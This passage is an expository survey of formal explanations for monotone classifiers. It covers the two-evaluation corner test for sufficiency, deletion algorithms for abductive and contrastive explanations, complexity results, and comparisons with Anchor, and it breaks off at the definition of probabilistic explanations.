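# Monotonicity as a route to tractable explanation and verification of learned models

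## Monotone functions, formal explanations and why they are hard to compute

A monotone model is one whose output never decreases when one input feature increases and the others stay the same. Many tasks call for this property. For example, a bank's classifier that grants an applicant a loan should not refuse the same applicant at a higher income. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) use this expectation as their example of behaviour a user may want to verify in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*. Researchers have built monotone versions of decision trees, rule lists, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks.

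Monotonicity can also make a trained model's decisions easier to explain. Popular tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, but they do not guarantee that the features they pick out determine it. Marques-Silva (2022) objects in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that such an explanation can fit a rejected loan application and an approved one equally well. In formal explainability, the field that survey covers, a set of features explains a prediction only if their values provably determine it. Proving this can be computationally infeasible for an unrestricted neural network, but two runs of the model can be enough if the network is monotone.

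### The order on inputs

Suppose a model has n features, and feature i ranges from a minimum λᵢ to a maximum μᵢ. An input a lies below an input b, written a ≤ b, if aᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every feature i. Many pairs of inputs are not comparable. For example, a student with 10 in the quiz and 4 in the exam lies neither above nor below a student with 4 in the quiz and 10 in the exam, so monotonicity does not constrain how a model ranks the two.

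The classes need an order as well, such as school grades running from F up to A. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, call a classifier κ fully monotonic if

a ≤ b implies κ(a) ≼ κ(b),

where ≼ is the order on the classes. This agrees with the one-feature-at-a-time description above, because one can walk from a to b by raising a single feature at each step, and the class never falls on the way. With yes/no features and two classes the definition becomes very concrete: a positive case stays positive when some of its features flip from 0 to 1.

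Increasing some features should make a positive outcome less likely, as more existing debt should for a loan approval. Audemard and colleagues call such a feature anti-monotone. It can be reversed by replacing xᵢ with λᵢ + μᵢ − xᵢ, which makes the model monotone in the new feature without changing its predictions. Reversal does not help when a feature's effect changes direction. In a diagnosis, for example, very low and very high body temperatures are both bad signs. A model that is monotone in some features and unrestricted in the rest is partially monotone, and the implication above then holds only for pairs a ≤ b that agree on every unrestricted feature. Where the distinction matters, a model that is monotone in every feature is called "fully monotone".

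It is not easy to tell from a trained model whether it is monotone. For Boolean multilayer perceptrons (neural networks with yes/no inputs and threshold units), Audemard and colleagues proved that even identifying the monotone features is intractable. The usual way round this is to make the model monotone by construction, and the simplest construction is a non-negative-weight network. Each unit in a network takes the outputs h₁, …, hₘ of the layer below and returns

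f(w₁h₁ + … + wₘhₘ + b),

where b is a constant called the bias and f is the activation function, for instance the ReLU, max(0, z). Suppose that no weight is negative and that f is non-decreasing. Then raising any hⱼ cannot lower the sum, and f cannot turn a larger sum into a smaller output, so every unit is a non-decreasing function of the layer below. Stacking non-decreasing functions gives a non-decreasing function, and the network is monotone.

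The bias can have either sign, because the argument does not depend on it. A final threshold that turns the output into a yes or a no is itself non-decreasing, so it preserves monotonicity. Non-negative weights are sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary. For example, on inputs between 0 and 1, the small network 1 − max(0, 1 − x) computes x, which is monotone, even though the network has two negative weights, whose effects cancel.

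### Sufficient sets and the two kinds of explanation

Fix an input v and its prediction κ(v). A set S of features is sufficient for the prediction if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

The features outside S are free. The inputs that agree with v on S form a box, in which each feature ranges independently over an interval (a single point for a fixed feature, the whole domain for a free one). When the features are yes/no, the inputs in the box are also called completions. The set of all features is always sufficient, and a sufficient set stays sufficient when it gains a feature, so the interesting sufficient sets are the minimal ones. An abductive explanation, which answers the question "why this prediction?", is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any one feature is removed.

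"Minimal sufficient reason", "AXp" and "prime-implicant explanation" all mean the same thing in the literature. The last term comes from Boolean logic, where a prime implicant of a formula is a conjunction of conditions that guarantees the formula and contains no superfluous condition. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) was an early application of the idea to classifiers.

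A contrastive explanation, or CXp, answers "why not another prediction?". It is a set Y of features such that

for some input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v),

and such that no smaller set inside Y has this property. In words, changing the features in Y can alter the prediction while all the others stay put.

Marques-Silva and colleagues illustrate both with a classifier for student grades, small enough to work through by hand. It has four features, each a mark from 0 to 10: a quiz Q, an exam X, homework H and an optional research project R, which counts as 0 if the student skips it. The score is

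max(0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H, R),

and the grade is A from 9 upwards, B from 7, C from 5, D from 4, E from 2, and F below that. No coefficient is negative and taking a maximum preserves order, so the classifier is monotone.

A student with marks (10, 10, 5, 0) has a weighted sum of 3 + 6 + 0.5 = 9.5 and gets an A. If the quiz and exam marks are fixed at 10, the grade stays an A whatever the other two marks are. Lowering the homework mark to 0 still leaves a score of exactly 9, which is an A, and the research mark is already at its lowest, so changing it cannot lower the grade. The set {quiz, exam} is therefore sufficient. If only the quiz mark can vary, lowering it to 0 reduces the score to 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 and the grade to C. If only the exam mark can vary, lowering it to 0 reduces the score to 3.5 and the grade to E. Every sufficient set must therefore contain both the quiz and the exam, so {quiz,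 exam} is the only abductive explanation.

The same sums give the contrastive explanations. The student loses the A if the quiz mark alone drops below about 8.3, or if the exam mark alone drops below about 9.2, so {quiz} and {exam} are both contrastive explanations. There are no others, because any larger set containing the quiz or the exam would not be minimal, and changing only the homework and research marks never alters the grade.

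### Hitting sets, and minimal as against smallest

The abductive explanation in this example takes one feature from each contrastive explanation, which illustrates a general result. A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one element with every member of the family, and it is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a hitting set. The abductive explanations of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. Marques-Silva and colleagues credit the proof for classifiers to Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), who built on Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems.

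A set S of features is sufficient if and only if it hits every contrastive explanation. If S misses some contrastive explanation Y, then all of Y is free when S is fixed, and changing Y can alter the prediction, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, then some change to the features outside S alters the prediction, so those features contain a contrastive explanation that S misses. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. Exchanging the roles of sufficient sets and contrastive explanations gives the other half of the duality, which holds for every classifier because the argument does not use monotonicity.

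A prediction can have several abductive explanations of different sizes. Shih and colleagues describe a monotone classifier for university admission with four yes/no features: work experience, first-time applicant, a pass in the entrance exam, and good school grades. It admits an applicant when the estimated probability reaches 0.5. For an applicant with all four features, work experience and good grades are enough for admission, since the estimate is still 0.91 when the other two are absent. Two sets of three features are also enough. First-time application, exam and grades give 0.61 without work experience, and work experience, first-time application and exam give 0.56 without good grades. Removing any feature from either set leaves a pair whose estimate is below 0.3. The prediction thus has three abductive explanations, one with two features and two with three.

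All three explanations are subset-minimal, meaning that removing any feature from one makes it insufficient. Only the pair is a smallest explanation, the one with the fewest features. By the duality, the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that share at least one feature with each of the three. These are all the pairs of features except first-time application and entrance exam. This applicant would still have been admitted after losing those two features, but not after losing any other pair.

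The distinction between subset-minimal and smallest explanations greatly affects how hard they are to compute. One can check that an explanation is subset-minimal by trying to drop each of its features in turn. Showing that it is the smallest requires ruling out every smaller set of features, including sets that have nothing in common with it. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats the two as separate computational problems: finding some subset-minimal explanation, and deciding whether an explanation with at most k features exists.

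### What explanation costs without monotonicity

Five complexity classes describe how hard these problems are. P contains the yes/no questions that an algorithm can answer in time polynomial in the size of the input. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those for which every "no" has one. The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ, contains questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, a condition checkable in polynomial time holds?". #P contains the problems of counting how many certificates exist. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most complexity theorists believe, though no one has proved, that complete problems for NP, coNP, Σ₂ᵖ and #P have no polynomial-time algorithms, and that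 those for Σ₂ᵖ are harder than those for NP.

When we can run a model but not otherwise inspect it, the natural way to measure an algorithm's work is to count evaluations, each of which is one run of the model on one input. A problem is tractable here if an algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the number of features and the time one evaluation takes.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard baseline. It compares three kinds of model with yes/no features: neural networks with ReLU activations; perceptrons, which have no hidden layers and compare one weighted sum with a threshold; and free binary decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees.

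| Question about a prediction | ReLU network | Perceptron | Decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a given set of features sufficient? | coNP-complete | P | P |
| Can changing at most k features alter the prediction? | NP-complete | P | P |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P | NP-complete |
| How many completions of a partial input does the model accept? | #P-complete | #P-complete | P |

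The second question concerns the smallest contrastive explanation and the third the smallest abductive one. The classes in the network column follow from the quantifiers in the definitions. A single completion with a different prediction proves that a set is not sufficient, so checking sufficiency is in coNP. To show that k changes can alter the prediction, it is enough to give the changed input, which is a certificate for "yes" and puts the problem in NP. No such certificate is known for the existence of a small sufficient set. Even given the right set, confirming that it is sufficient requires showing that all its completions have the same prediction. The problem is therefore whether there exists a small set such that, for all its completions, the prediction stays the same, which is the form of a Σ₂ᵖ problem.

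The main difficulty is the number of completions. If m yes/no features are free, the box contains 2ᵐ of them. At a million evaluations per second, checking them all takes about 18 minutes for 30 free features and more than 36,000 years for 60. A few evaluations are enough to determine the rest for a perceptron, but not always for an unrestricted network, because such a network can compute anything that a logical circuit can. Barceló and colleagues show how to build the gates from ReLU units. A unit with weight −1 and bias 1 turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, which makes it a NOT gate, and a unit with n weights of 1 and a bias of −(n − 1) is an AND gate.

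Checking whether a set of features is sufficient for a prediction is at least as hard as checking whether a logical formula is unsatisfiable, which is a coNP-complete problem. Given any formula, we can translate it into a network and run the network on an arbitrary input. If the output is 1, the formula is satisfiable. If the output is 0, we check whether the empty set of features is sufficient for that prediction, meaning that the network outputs 0 on every input. This is true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A formula may have only one satisfying assignment among the 2ⁿ inputs, and the outputs on the others need not reveal it. The translation uses a negative weight for the NOT gate, so it does not work for networks with only non-negative weights.

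Every perceptron is monotone once we reverse the features with negative weights, so the perceptron column is relevant to monotone models. Its three entries of P are encouraging, but they also depend partly on linearity. Barceló and colleagues find the smallest sufficient set by ranking the features by their weights, and a monotone model in general has no such weights. Counting completions, in the last row, is #P-complete even for perceptrons, so monotonicity alone cannot make it easy.

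Asking for less than certainty does not make small sufficient sets easy to find. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, argue that exact sufficiency is often too strict for inputs such as images. Altering a small patch can change the prediction, so a sufficient set has to cover much of the picture, whatever the size of the object in it. They instead study sets that preserve the prediction with probability at least δ when the free features take random values. For δ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether a set of at most k features does this is complete for NP^PP, a class at least as hard as Σ₂ᵖ. The problem is hard because there are many candidate sets and many completions of each. Sampling handles the completions reasonably well if some error near δ is acceptable, but the search over candidate sets remains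 hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any constant between 0 and 1. Returning all d features already guarantees a factor of d, so this result rules out any guarantee much better than the trivial one.

For exact sufficiency, Wäldchen and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Eiter and Gottlob that finding small prime implicants is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, the same level that Barceló and colleagues arrive at. Audemard and colleagues consider a wider range of tasks, with nine explanation and verification queries that include deriving a single prime-implicant explanation. All nine are tractable for decision trees, but none is tractable for Boolean multilayer perceptrons.

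These are worst-case results, and Marques-Silva warns against reading "NP-hard" as "unsolvable in practice". Modern satisfiability solvers, which search for an assignment that makes a logical formula true, routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. The warning is fair, but Wäldchen and colleagues observe that practical methods for finding small prime implicants need highly optimised solvers even for models with relatively few features. A solver also needs the model's internals written out as logic or arithmetic, so it cannot be applied to a model that one can only run.

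Finding one subset-minimal abductive explanation is the easiest of the hard problems. An algorithm can start from the full set of features, try to drop each in turn, and keep only those whose removal breaks sufficiency. This takes only one sufficiency check per feature, but each check is coNP-complete for an unrestricted network.

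## Why two evaluations decide whether a set of features is sufficient

For a monotone model, two evaluations can replace that coNP-complete check. Suppose we want to know whether a set S of features is sufficient for the prediction κ(v). We build two inputs that agree with v on S. In the low corner ℓ every other feature takes its minimum, and in the high corner u every other feature takes its maximum:

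ℓᵢ = uᵢ = vᵢ for i in S,

ℓᵢ = λᵢ and uᵢ = μᵢ for i outside S.

The corner test runs the model on both inputs, and the set S is sufficient if and only if the two predictions are equal.

### Proof of the corner test

Suppose that κ(ℓ) = κ(u), and let x be any input that agrees with v on S. On the features in S, the inputs ℓ, x and u coincide. On every free feature, λᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ μᵢ. Therefore ℓ ≤ x ≤ u, and monotonicity gives

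κ(ℓ) ≼ κ(x) ≼ κ(u).

The two ends are the same class, so κ(x) must be that class too. Since v is one possible value of x, that class is κ(v), so S is sufficient.

Now suppose that κ(ℓ) ≠ κ(u). Then at least one of these predictions differs from κ(v). Both corners agree with v on S, so S is not sufficient.

Only the first half of the proof uses monotonicity. If the corners have different predictions, S is insufficient for any model, but equal predictions do not guarantee that S is sufficient when the model is not monotone. For example, a model might output 1 only when exactly one of two yes/no features is present. With both features free, it outputs 0 at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) but 1 at (0, 1) and (1, 0).

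The proof also assumes that each feature has a smallest and a largest value, since otherwise there are no corners to evaluate. Some features, such as income, have no natural maximum, so someone has to choose one, and the choice can affect the result. In the grade classifier from the previous section, the student with marks (10, 10, 5, 0) needs both the quiz and the exam to secure an A. If quiz marks could not fall below 9, the exam and the homework would be enough, because the score would be at least 2.7 + 6 + 0.5 = 9.2. Widening the bounds enlarges the box, so it can make a sufficient set insufficient but never the reverse.

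Finally, the features must be able to vary independently. Otherwise, a corner may be an impossible input, such as an 18-year-old with 40 years of employment, and a different prediction there does not show that the prediction can change for real cases.

Anyone who can run the model can confirm that a set is sufficient by repeating the corner test's two evaluations. When the test fails, one of the corners is a counterexample, an input with a different prediction.

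One evaluation is enough when κ(v) is the highest class. Since v ≤ u, the prediction at the high corner cannot be below κ(v), so it must equal κ(v), and only the low corner needs testing. If κ(v) is the lowest class, only the high corner needs testing. A yes/no classifier has only a highest and a lowest class, so it never needs more than one evaluation per test. A grade of C needs both evaluations, because changes to the free features could raise or lower it.

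### Finding one abductive explanation

Marques-Silva and colleagues combine the corner test with the feature-by-feature deletion described at the end of the previous section. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) credits the deletion method to Chinneck and Dravnieks (1991), and it works for any property that a set keeps when it gains elements. For a monotone classifier the algorithm runs as follows:

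1. Set both corners equal to v, so that every feature is fixed.
2. Take the next feature i and free it, by lowering ℓᵢ to λᵢ and raising uᵢ to μᵢ.
3. Evaluate the model at both corners. If the predictions are equal, leave the feature free. If they differ, restore vᵢ in both corners and put the feature in the explanation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had its turn, then return the explanation.

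The corners carry over from one feature to the next, so each test takes account of all the features that the algorithm has already freed. For the student with marks (10, 10, 5, 0), where the features are the quiz, exam, homework and research marks in that order, a run looks like this:

| Feature freed | Low corner | Score and grade | High corner | Score and grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
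| Quiz | (0, 10, 5, 0) | 6.5, C | (10, 10, 5, 0) | 9.5, A | Keep |
| Exam | (10, 0, 5, 0) | 3.5, E | (10, 10, 5, 0) | 9.5, A | Keep |
| Homework | (10, 10, 0, 0) | 9, A | (10, 10, 10, 0) | 10, A | Drop |
| Research | (10, 10, 0, 0) | 9, A | (10, 10, 10, 10) | 10, A | Drop |

Freeing the quiz or the exam could lower the grade, so the algorithm restores both marks to 10. With those fixed, the homework and research marks can take any value without changing the A. The algorithm returns {quiz, exam}, the only abductive explanation, as shown by hand in the previous section.

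A single pass is enough to make the explanation minimal. The algorithm keeps a feature when freeing it changes the prediction at one of the corners. Freeing other features later enlarges the box, so freeing the kept feature as well would still include the input with the different prediction. The algorithm therefore never has to return to a feature it has kept.

### Finding one contrastive explanation

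The second algorithm works in the opposite direction, starting with every feature free, so that ℓ = (λ₁, …, λₙ) and u = (μ₁, …, μₙ). If the model makes the same prediction at both points, it makes that prediction everywhere, and no contrastive explanation exists. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes the features one at a time at their values in v. If the predictions at ℓ and u still differ, the remaining free features can change the prediction, so the algorithm keeps the feature fixed and leaves it out of the explanation. If the predictions become equal, the remaining free features can no longer change the prediction, so the algorithm frees the feature again and adds it to the explanation.

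For the same student, the initial corners are (0, 0, 0, 0), with an F, and (10, 10, 10, 10), with an A. The run continues as follows:

| Feature fixed | Low corner | Score and grade | High corner | Score and grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz at 10 | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 3, E | (10, 10, 10, 10) | 10, A | Leave out |
| Exam at 10 | (10, 10, 0, 0) | 9, A | (10, 10, 10, 10) | 10, A | Include |
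| Homework at 5 | (10, 0, 5, 0) | 3.5, E | (10, 10, 5, 10) | 10, A | Leave out |
| Research at 0 | (10, 0, 5, 0) | 3.5, E | (10, 10, 5, 0) | 9.5, A | Leave out |

Fixing the exam at 10 guarantees an A, since the quiz is already fixed at 10. The algorithm therefore frees the exam again, which returns the exam mark in the low corner to 0 for the last two rows. The result is {exam}. The final low corner, (10, 0, 5, 0), represents a student who differs from the original only in the exam mark and gets an E.

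This explanation is also minimal after one pass. The algorithm includes a feature only if the prediction is constant on the box that remains when the feature is fixed. Fixing more features shrinks the box, and the prediction stays constant on any box inside it.

### How much the algorithms cost

Each algorithm runs the model twice per feature, so n features take 2n evaluations, plus two more at the start of the contrastive algorithm. If one evaluation takes time T, the total time is proportional to nT. An abductive explanation of a monotone model with 60 features takes 120 evaluations. At a million evaluations per second, that is about a tenth of a millisecond, while trying every completion would take more than 36,000 years.

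Both algorithms use the model only by running it on chosen inputs, so all they need to know about it is that it is monotone. The model can be a neural network or a set of trees, and neither algorithm needs a logical encoding of it or a solver.

For large models with short explanations, an algorithm can save evaluations by testing several features together. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* mentions two such methods, QuickXplain and Progression, as alternatives to deleting one feature at a time. A simple version uses binary search to find the first feature that breaks sufficiency when the features are freed in order. With 1,000 features, a search can find it in 10 corner tests. The algorithm keeps that feature fixed and searches again from the next one. An explanation with five features then takes at most six searches, or 60 corner tests instead of 1,000, and is the same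 one that deleting one feature at a time would produce.

### The order of the features decides which explanation comes out

The grade of the student with marks (10, 10, 5, 0) has only one abductive explanation, so the algorithm finds it whatever the order. But the grade has two contrastive explanations, and the order determines which one the algorithm returns. If the algorithm starts with the exam instead of the quiz, fixing the exam at 10 leaves the low corner at (0, 10, 0, 0), with a score of 6 and a C. The two corners still have different grades, so the exam stays fixed. Fixing the quiz as well would guarantee an A, so the algorithm leaves the quiz free and returns {quiz}.

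A slide presentation by Marques-Silva and colleagues contains an example in which the order also affects the abductive explanation. A master's course in computer science admits applicants who meet three conditions:

- a degree in computer science, mathematics or electrical engineering;
- a final exam mark of at least 60, or at least one year of work experience;
- at least two of three classes (programming, algorithmics and operations research).

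One successful applicant has a computer science degree, an exam mark of 65, a year and a half of work experience, and courses in programming and algorithmics. Admission is the higher of two classes, so the algorithm tests only the low corner. Removing the degree or either course leads to rejection, so these three features are in every explanation. Each explanation also needs either the exam mark or the work experience, but not both, so the algorithm drops whichever of the two it tests first and keeps the other.

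The algorithm tends to drop the features it tests early and keep those it tests late. It can find any abductive explanation E by testing all the features outside E first. During those tests, the fixed features always include E, so they remain sufficient and the algorithm drops every feature outside E. It then keeps every feature in E, because E is minimal. A bank that prefers explanations in terms of income and debt can therefore test those features last.

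The order can also affect the length of the explanation. For a student with 10 in everything, if the research mark comes last, the algorithm frees the quiz, exam and homework marks without affecting the A, because the research mark alone gives a score of 10. It returns {research}. If the research mark comes first, the algorithm frees it, because the other three marks also give a score of 10, and then returns {quiz, exam}. Both explanations are subset-minimal, but the second is twice as long. No known ordering rule always produces a smallest explanation efficiently.

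### Earlier methods

The basic idea is older than explainable machine learning. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* treats it as well known that prime implicants of monotone functions can be computed in polynomial time, and cites work by Goldsmith and co-authors from 2005 and 2008. The 2008 paper, *Complexity of DNF minimization and isomorphism testing for monotone formulas*, shows that monotonicity also helps with the related problem of deciding whether a given conjunction is a prime implicant of a formula. For arbitrary formulas this problem is complete for DP, the class of problems that combine one NP question with one coNP question. Here the coNP question is whether the conjunction guarantees the formula, and the NP question is whether it stops doing so when any condition is removed. For monotone formulas the problem is in L, the subclass of P containing problems that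 can be solved with a logarithmic amount of working memory.

The monotone case is simple. We set the variables in the conjunction to 1 and all others to 0, and check that the formula is true. We then set each variable in the conjunction to 0 in turn, and check that the formula becomes false. These are the same low-corner evaluations as before. Marques-Silva and colleagues extend the method from yes/no variables to integers and real numbers, from two classes to any number, and from written formulas to models that we can only run.

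In 2018, Shih and colleagues used a method that needs more computation. They convert a Bayesian network classifier, which predicts a class from a probability model of the features, into an ordered decision diagram, a graph that tests the features in a fixed order and ends in a yes or a no. Explanations are easy to extract from the diagram. For naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features as independent once the class is known, the bound on the diagram's size grows as b^(n/2), where n is the number of features and b is the largest number of values a feature can take. For the more general latent-tree classifiers, it grows as b^(3n/4). With 60 yes/no features, these expressions come to about a billion and about 35 trillion. The diagrams are often much smaller in practice, but Shih and colleagues prove that the conversion is NP-hard even for naive Bayes, so they do not expect a much better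 guarantee.

For one explanation of a classifier that is known to be monotone, 120 evaluations are clearly preferable to building the diagram. But the diagram also works for classifiers that are not monotone, and once it is built, one can count all the inputs with a positive prediction in time proportional to its size. In time quadratic in its size, one can also check whether a classifier with yes/no features is monotone, a property the corner test relies on but does not check.

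### Comparison with Anchor

In 2021 Marques-Silva and colleagues compared MonoXP, their implementation of the algorithms, with Anchor, a heuristic explainer by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018). Anchor samples variations of an input and searches for a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. It can explain any classifier and does not use monotonicity.

The comparison used two small datasets. The classifier for the first, Bankruptcy Risk, was a monotone decision tree, and the researchers had to drop one case to make the data monotone. The classifier for the second, a monotone subset of the Pima diabetes data, was a monotone ensemble of trees.

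| | Bankruptcy Risk | Pima subset |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions explained | 39 | 69 |
| Evaluations, MonoXP | 24 | 16 |
| Evaluations, Anchor | 1,217 | 2,967 |
| Seconds per explanation, MonoXP | 0.009 | 1.8 |
| Seconds per explanation, Anchor | 0.11 | 11.2 |
| Average features per explanation, MonoXP | 2.0 | 1.27 |
| Average features per explanation, Anchor | 2.18 | 1.26 |
| Predictions for which Anchor's explanation was wrong | 64.1% | 18.8% |

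MonoXP used 24 evaluations on the dataset with 12 features and 16 on the one with 8, or two per feature. Anchor needed about 50 and 185 times as many, but took only about 12 and 6 times as long to run. Even with the guarantee, MonoXP's explanations were slightly shorter than Anchor's on one dataset and almost the same length on the other.

An explanation from Anchor counts as wrong here if it fails as a guarantee, meaning that some input satisfies it but gets a different prediction. This happened for 25 of the 39 bankruptcy predictions and 13 of the 69 diabetes predictions. The standard is stricter than Anchor's own aim, which is to find rules that hold with high probability, and some of the counterexamples may be inputs that rarely occur.

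The number of evaluations is more certain than Anchor's error rate. The algorithm is designed to make two evaluations per feature, whatever the dataset. Anchor's error rate was measured on 108 predictions by two models, and it was more than three times as high for one model as for the other. Marques-Silva and colleagues note that their tests were limited because few monotone classifiers are publicly available. They also acknowledge that their speed advantage depends on the model not having a very large number of features. With about 600 features, their algorithm would need as many evaluations as Anchor used on the bankruptcy data.

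Explaining a prediction can still take a long time if the classifier is slow to run. In a separate experiment, the classifier was a neural network wrapped in a monotone envelope by COMET, a tool by Sivaraman and colleagues (2020). MonoXP listed all the explanations of each prediction, 2.35 on average, for 100 cases from a dataset about the fuel consumption of cars. This took an average of 105.92 seconds per prediction, of which 105.90 were spent running the classifier.

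### Machine-checked proofs

A correct algorithm can still have a faulty implementation. In a 2025 paper, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva reported bugs in PyXAI, a tool that computes formal explanations. The research laboratory CRIL has published test files for the paper's examples, including one about a bug in a tie-breaking rule. A user who relies on a formal explanation for its guarantee has little reason to suspect such an error.

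In *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023) address this problem for monotone classifiers by proving the two algorithms correct in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof mechanically, and extracting working code from the proofs. The guarantee carries over to the code, but it holds only if the classifier is monotone, as the proofs assume.

They also prove that the algorithms work for a larger family, which they call stable classifiers. The algorithms check only whether the two predictions in the corner test are equal, never which is higher, so every step gives the same result even if we rename the classes of a monotone classifier and lose their order. The algorithms require only that, whenever two inputs ℓ ≤ u have the same prediction, every input between them has it too.

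### Which other classifiers are easy to explain

Some classifiers that are not monotone also have tractable explanations. *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers* (Cooper and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives a general criterion for classifiers with two classes, positive and negative. It applies to families that are closed under fixing features, meaning that setting some features of a classifier in the family to constants always gives another classifier in the family. Monotone classifiers form such a family, because a function that never decreases in any feature still never decreases in the remaining features when some are held constant.

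A family of this kind has a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one abductive explanation of a positive decision if and only if it has one for deciding whether a classifier in the family is always positive. The same equivalence holds between explaining negative decisions and deciding whether a classifier is always negative.

One direction follows from the deletion algorithm. A set S is sufficient for a positive decision exactly when fixing the features in S leaves a classifier that is always positive. Because the family is closed under fixing features, this classifier also belongs to it. A fast way to decide whether a classifier in the family is always positive therefore gives a fast sufficiency check, and the deletion algorithm needs n such checks.

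The other direction resembles the previous section's hardness proof for networks, but uses an explanation instead of the sufficiency check. We run the classifier on an arbitrary input and, if the decision is positive, ask for an explanation. The classifier is always positive exactly when the explanation is the empty set. No other set can be the explanation in that case, because every other set contains the empty set and is therefore not minimal.

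The criterion is easiest to apply to classifiers that compute a score f(x) and return a positive decision when it exceeds a threshold t. Such a classifier is always positive if the minimum of f is above t, and always negative if the maximum is at most t. Positive decisions are therefore tractable to explain if f is easy to minimise, and negative ones if f is easy to maximise.

A monotone score is lowest at the lowest input and highest at the highest input, so finding each extreme takes one evaluation. The extremes of a linear score are just as easy to find, by setting each feature to its minimum or maximum depending on the sign of its weight.

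Submodular scores are different. A function f is submodular if every pair of inputs a and b satisfies

f(a) + f(b) ≥ f(a ∧ b) + f(a ∨ b).

Here a ∧ b takes the lower of the two values for each feature, and a ∨ b takes the higher. With yes/no features, the inequality means that adding a feature contributes less when more of the others are already present. Cooper and Marques-Silva describe a bank that scores couples applying for a loan. The score rises with their salaries and gives the higher salary at least as much weight as the lower. It includes a bonus if at least one partner has reached a minimum age, and another if at least one is below a maximum age. The score is submodular, but the second bonus keeps it from being monotone.

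Polynomial-time algorithms can minimise submodular functions over finite ordered domains, but cannot maximise them unless P = NP. Assuming P ≠ NP, positive decisions of submodular classifiers are tractable to explain and negative decisions are not.

Graph cuts show why high scores can be easier to explain than low ones. Suppose a map has towns connected by roads, and a yes/no feature for each town assigns it to one of two districts. The score is the number of roads that cross between the districts, which is a submodular function. To explain why a division has a high score, we need to find the smallest number of crossings possible when some towns' districts are fixed. This is the minimum cut problem, which has fast algorithms. To explain a low score, we need the largest number of crossings, which is the maximum cut problem and is NP-hard.

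The asymmetry is reversed for formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are true if at least one of a list of conjunctions is true. Such a formula is always false exactly when every conjunction contradicts itself, which is easy to check, but deciding whether it is always true is coNP-complete. Negative decisions of DNF classifiers are therefore tractable to explain, while positive ones are not unless P = NP.

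| Family | Is it always positive? | Is it always negative? | Decisions with tractable explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | One evaluation, at the lowest input | One evaluation, at the highest input | Both |
| Linear | Each feature at its worst end | Each feature at its best end | Both |
| Submodular | Polynomial-time minimisation | Intractable maximisation | Positive |
| DNF | coNP-complete | Easy | Negative |

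The same classification applies to contrastive explanations. Changing a given set of features can alter a positive decision exactly when the classifier that remains after fixing the other features is not always positive, so both kinds of explanation require the same test. Cooper and Marques-Silva prove that finding one contrastive explanation of a positive decision is tractable if and only if finding one abductive explanation is, and likewise for negative decisions.

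It matters that both questions are tractable when there is no particular input to explain, as when a customer asks what would guarantee a loan before applying for one. Cooper and Marques-Silva call the answer an absolute explanation, a minimal set of feature values that ensures a given class. For families closed under fixing features, with finitely many values for each feature, finding one is tractable exactly when both questions are. Monotone and linear classifiers meet this condition, but submodular and DNF classifiers do not unless P = NP. For a monotone classifier, we can take the highest possible input and explain its prediction. In the grade classifier, that input is a student with 10 in everything. Explaining that student's A shows that a 10 in the research project guarantees any student an A, as does a 10 in both the quiz and the exam.

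## Monotone models and monotone sufficiency tests are different things

The deletion algorithm relies on two kinds of monotonicity, one in the model and one in the sufficiency test. The model's output must not fall when a feature's value rises, and a set of features that passes the test must still pass when another feature is added. The exact sufficiency test is monotone for every model. Work on attribution scores such as SHAP uses the word in a third sense, for an axiom requiring that a feature's score not fall if its contribution to every set of other features stays the same or grows.

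### What the deletion algorithm needs

A sufficient set is minimal if none of its proper subsets is sufficient. A set of 20 features has more than a million proper subsets, so checking them all would be slow even if each check were fast. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) points out that, with a monotone test, it is enough to check the 20 subsets missing exactly one feature. If any smaller subset were sufficient, we could add features back until only one was missing, and the result would still be sufficient. The algorithm can therefore delete features one at a time. This argument does not use the order on feature values.

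Each check is fast for a monotone model because the corner test applies. Other models can have fast checks for other reasons. A decision tree need not be monotone, but Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) note in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that sufficiency can be checked in time linear in the size of the tree, so deletion is fast there too. For an unrestricted neural network, deletion is still correct and takes one check per feature, but each check is coNP-complete.

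### Probabilistic explanations

The test can stop being monotone if the prediction need only hold with probability at least δ, as in the work of Wäldchen and colleagues. Marques-Silva considers such explanations because exact ones are often too long for people to take in. Formally, a set S is δ-sufficient for the prediction κ(v) if

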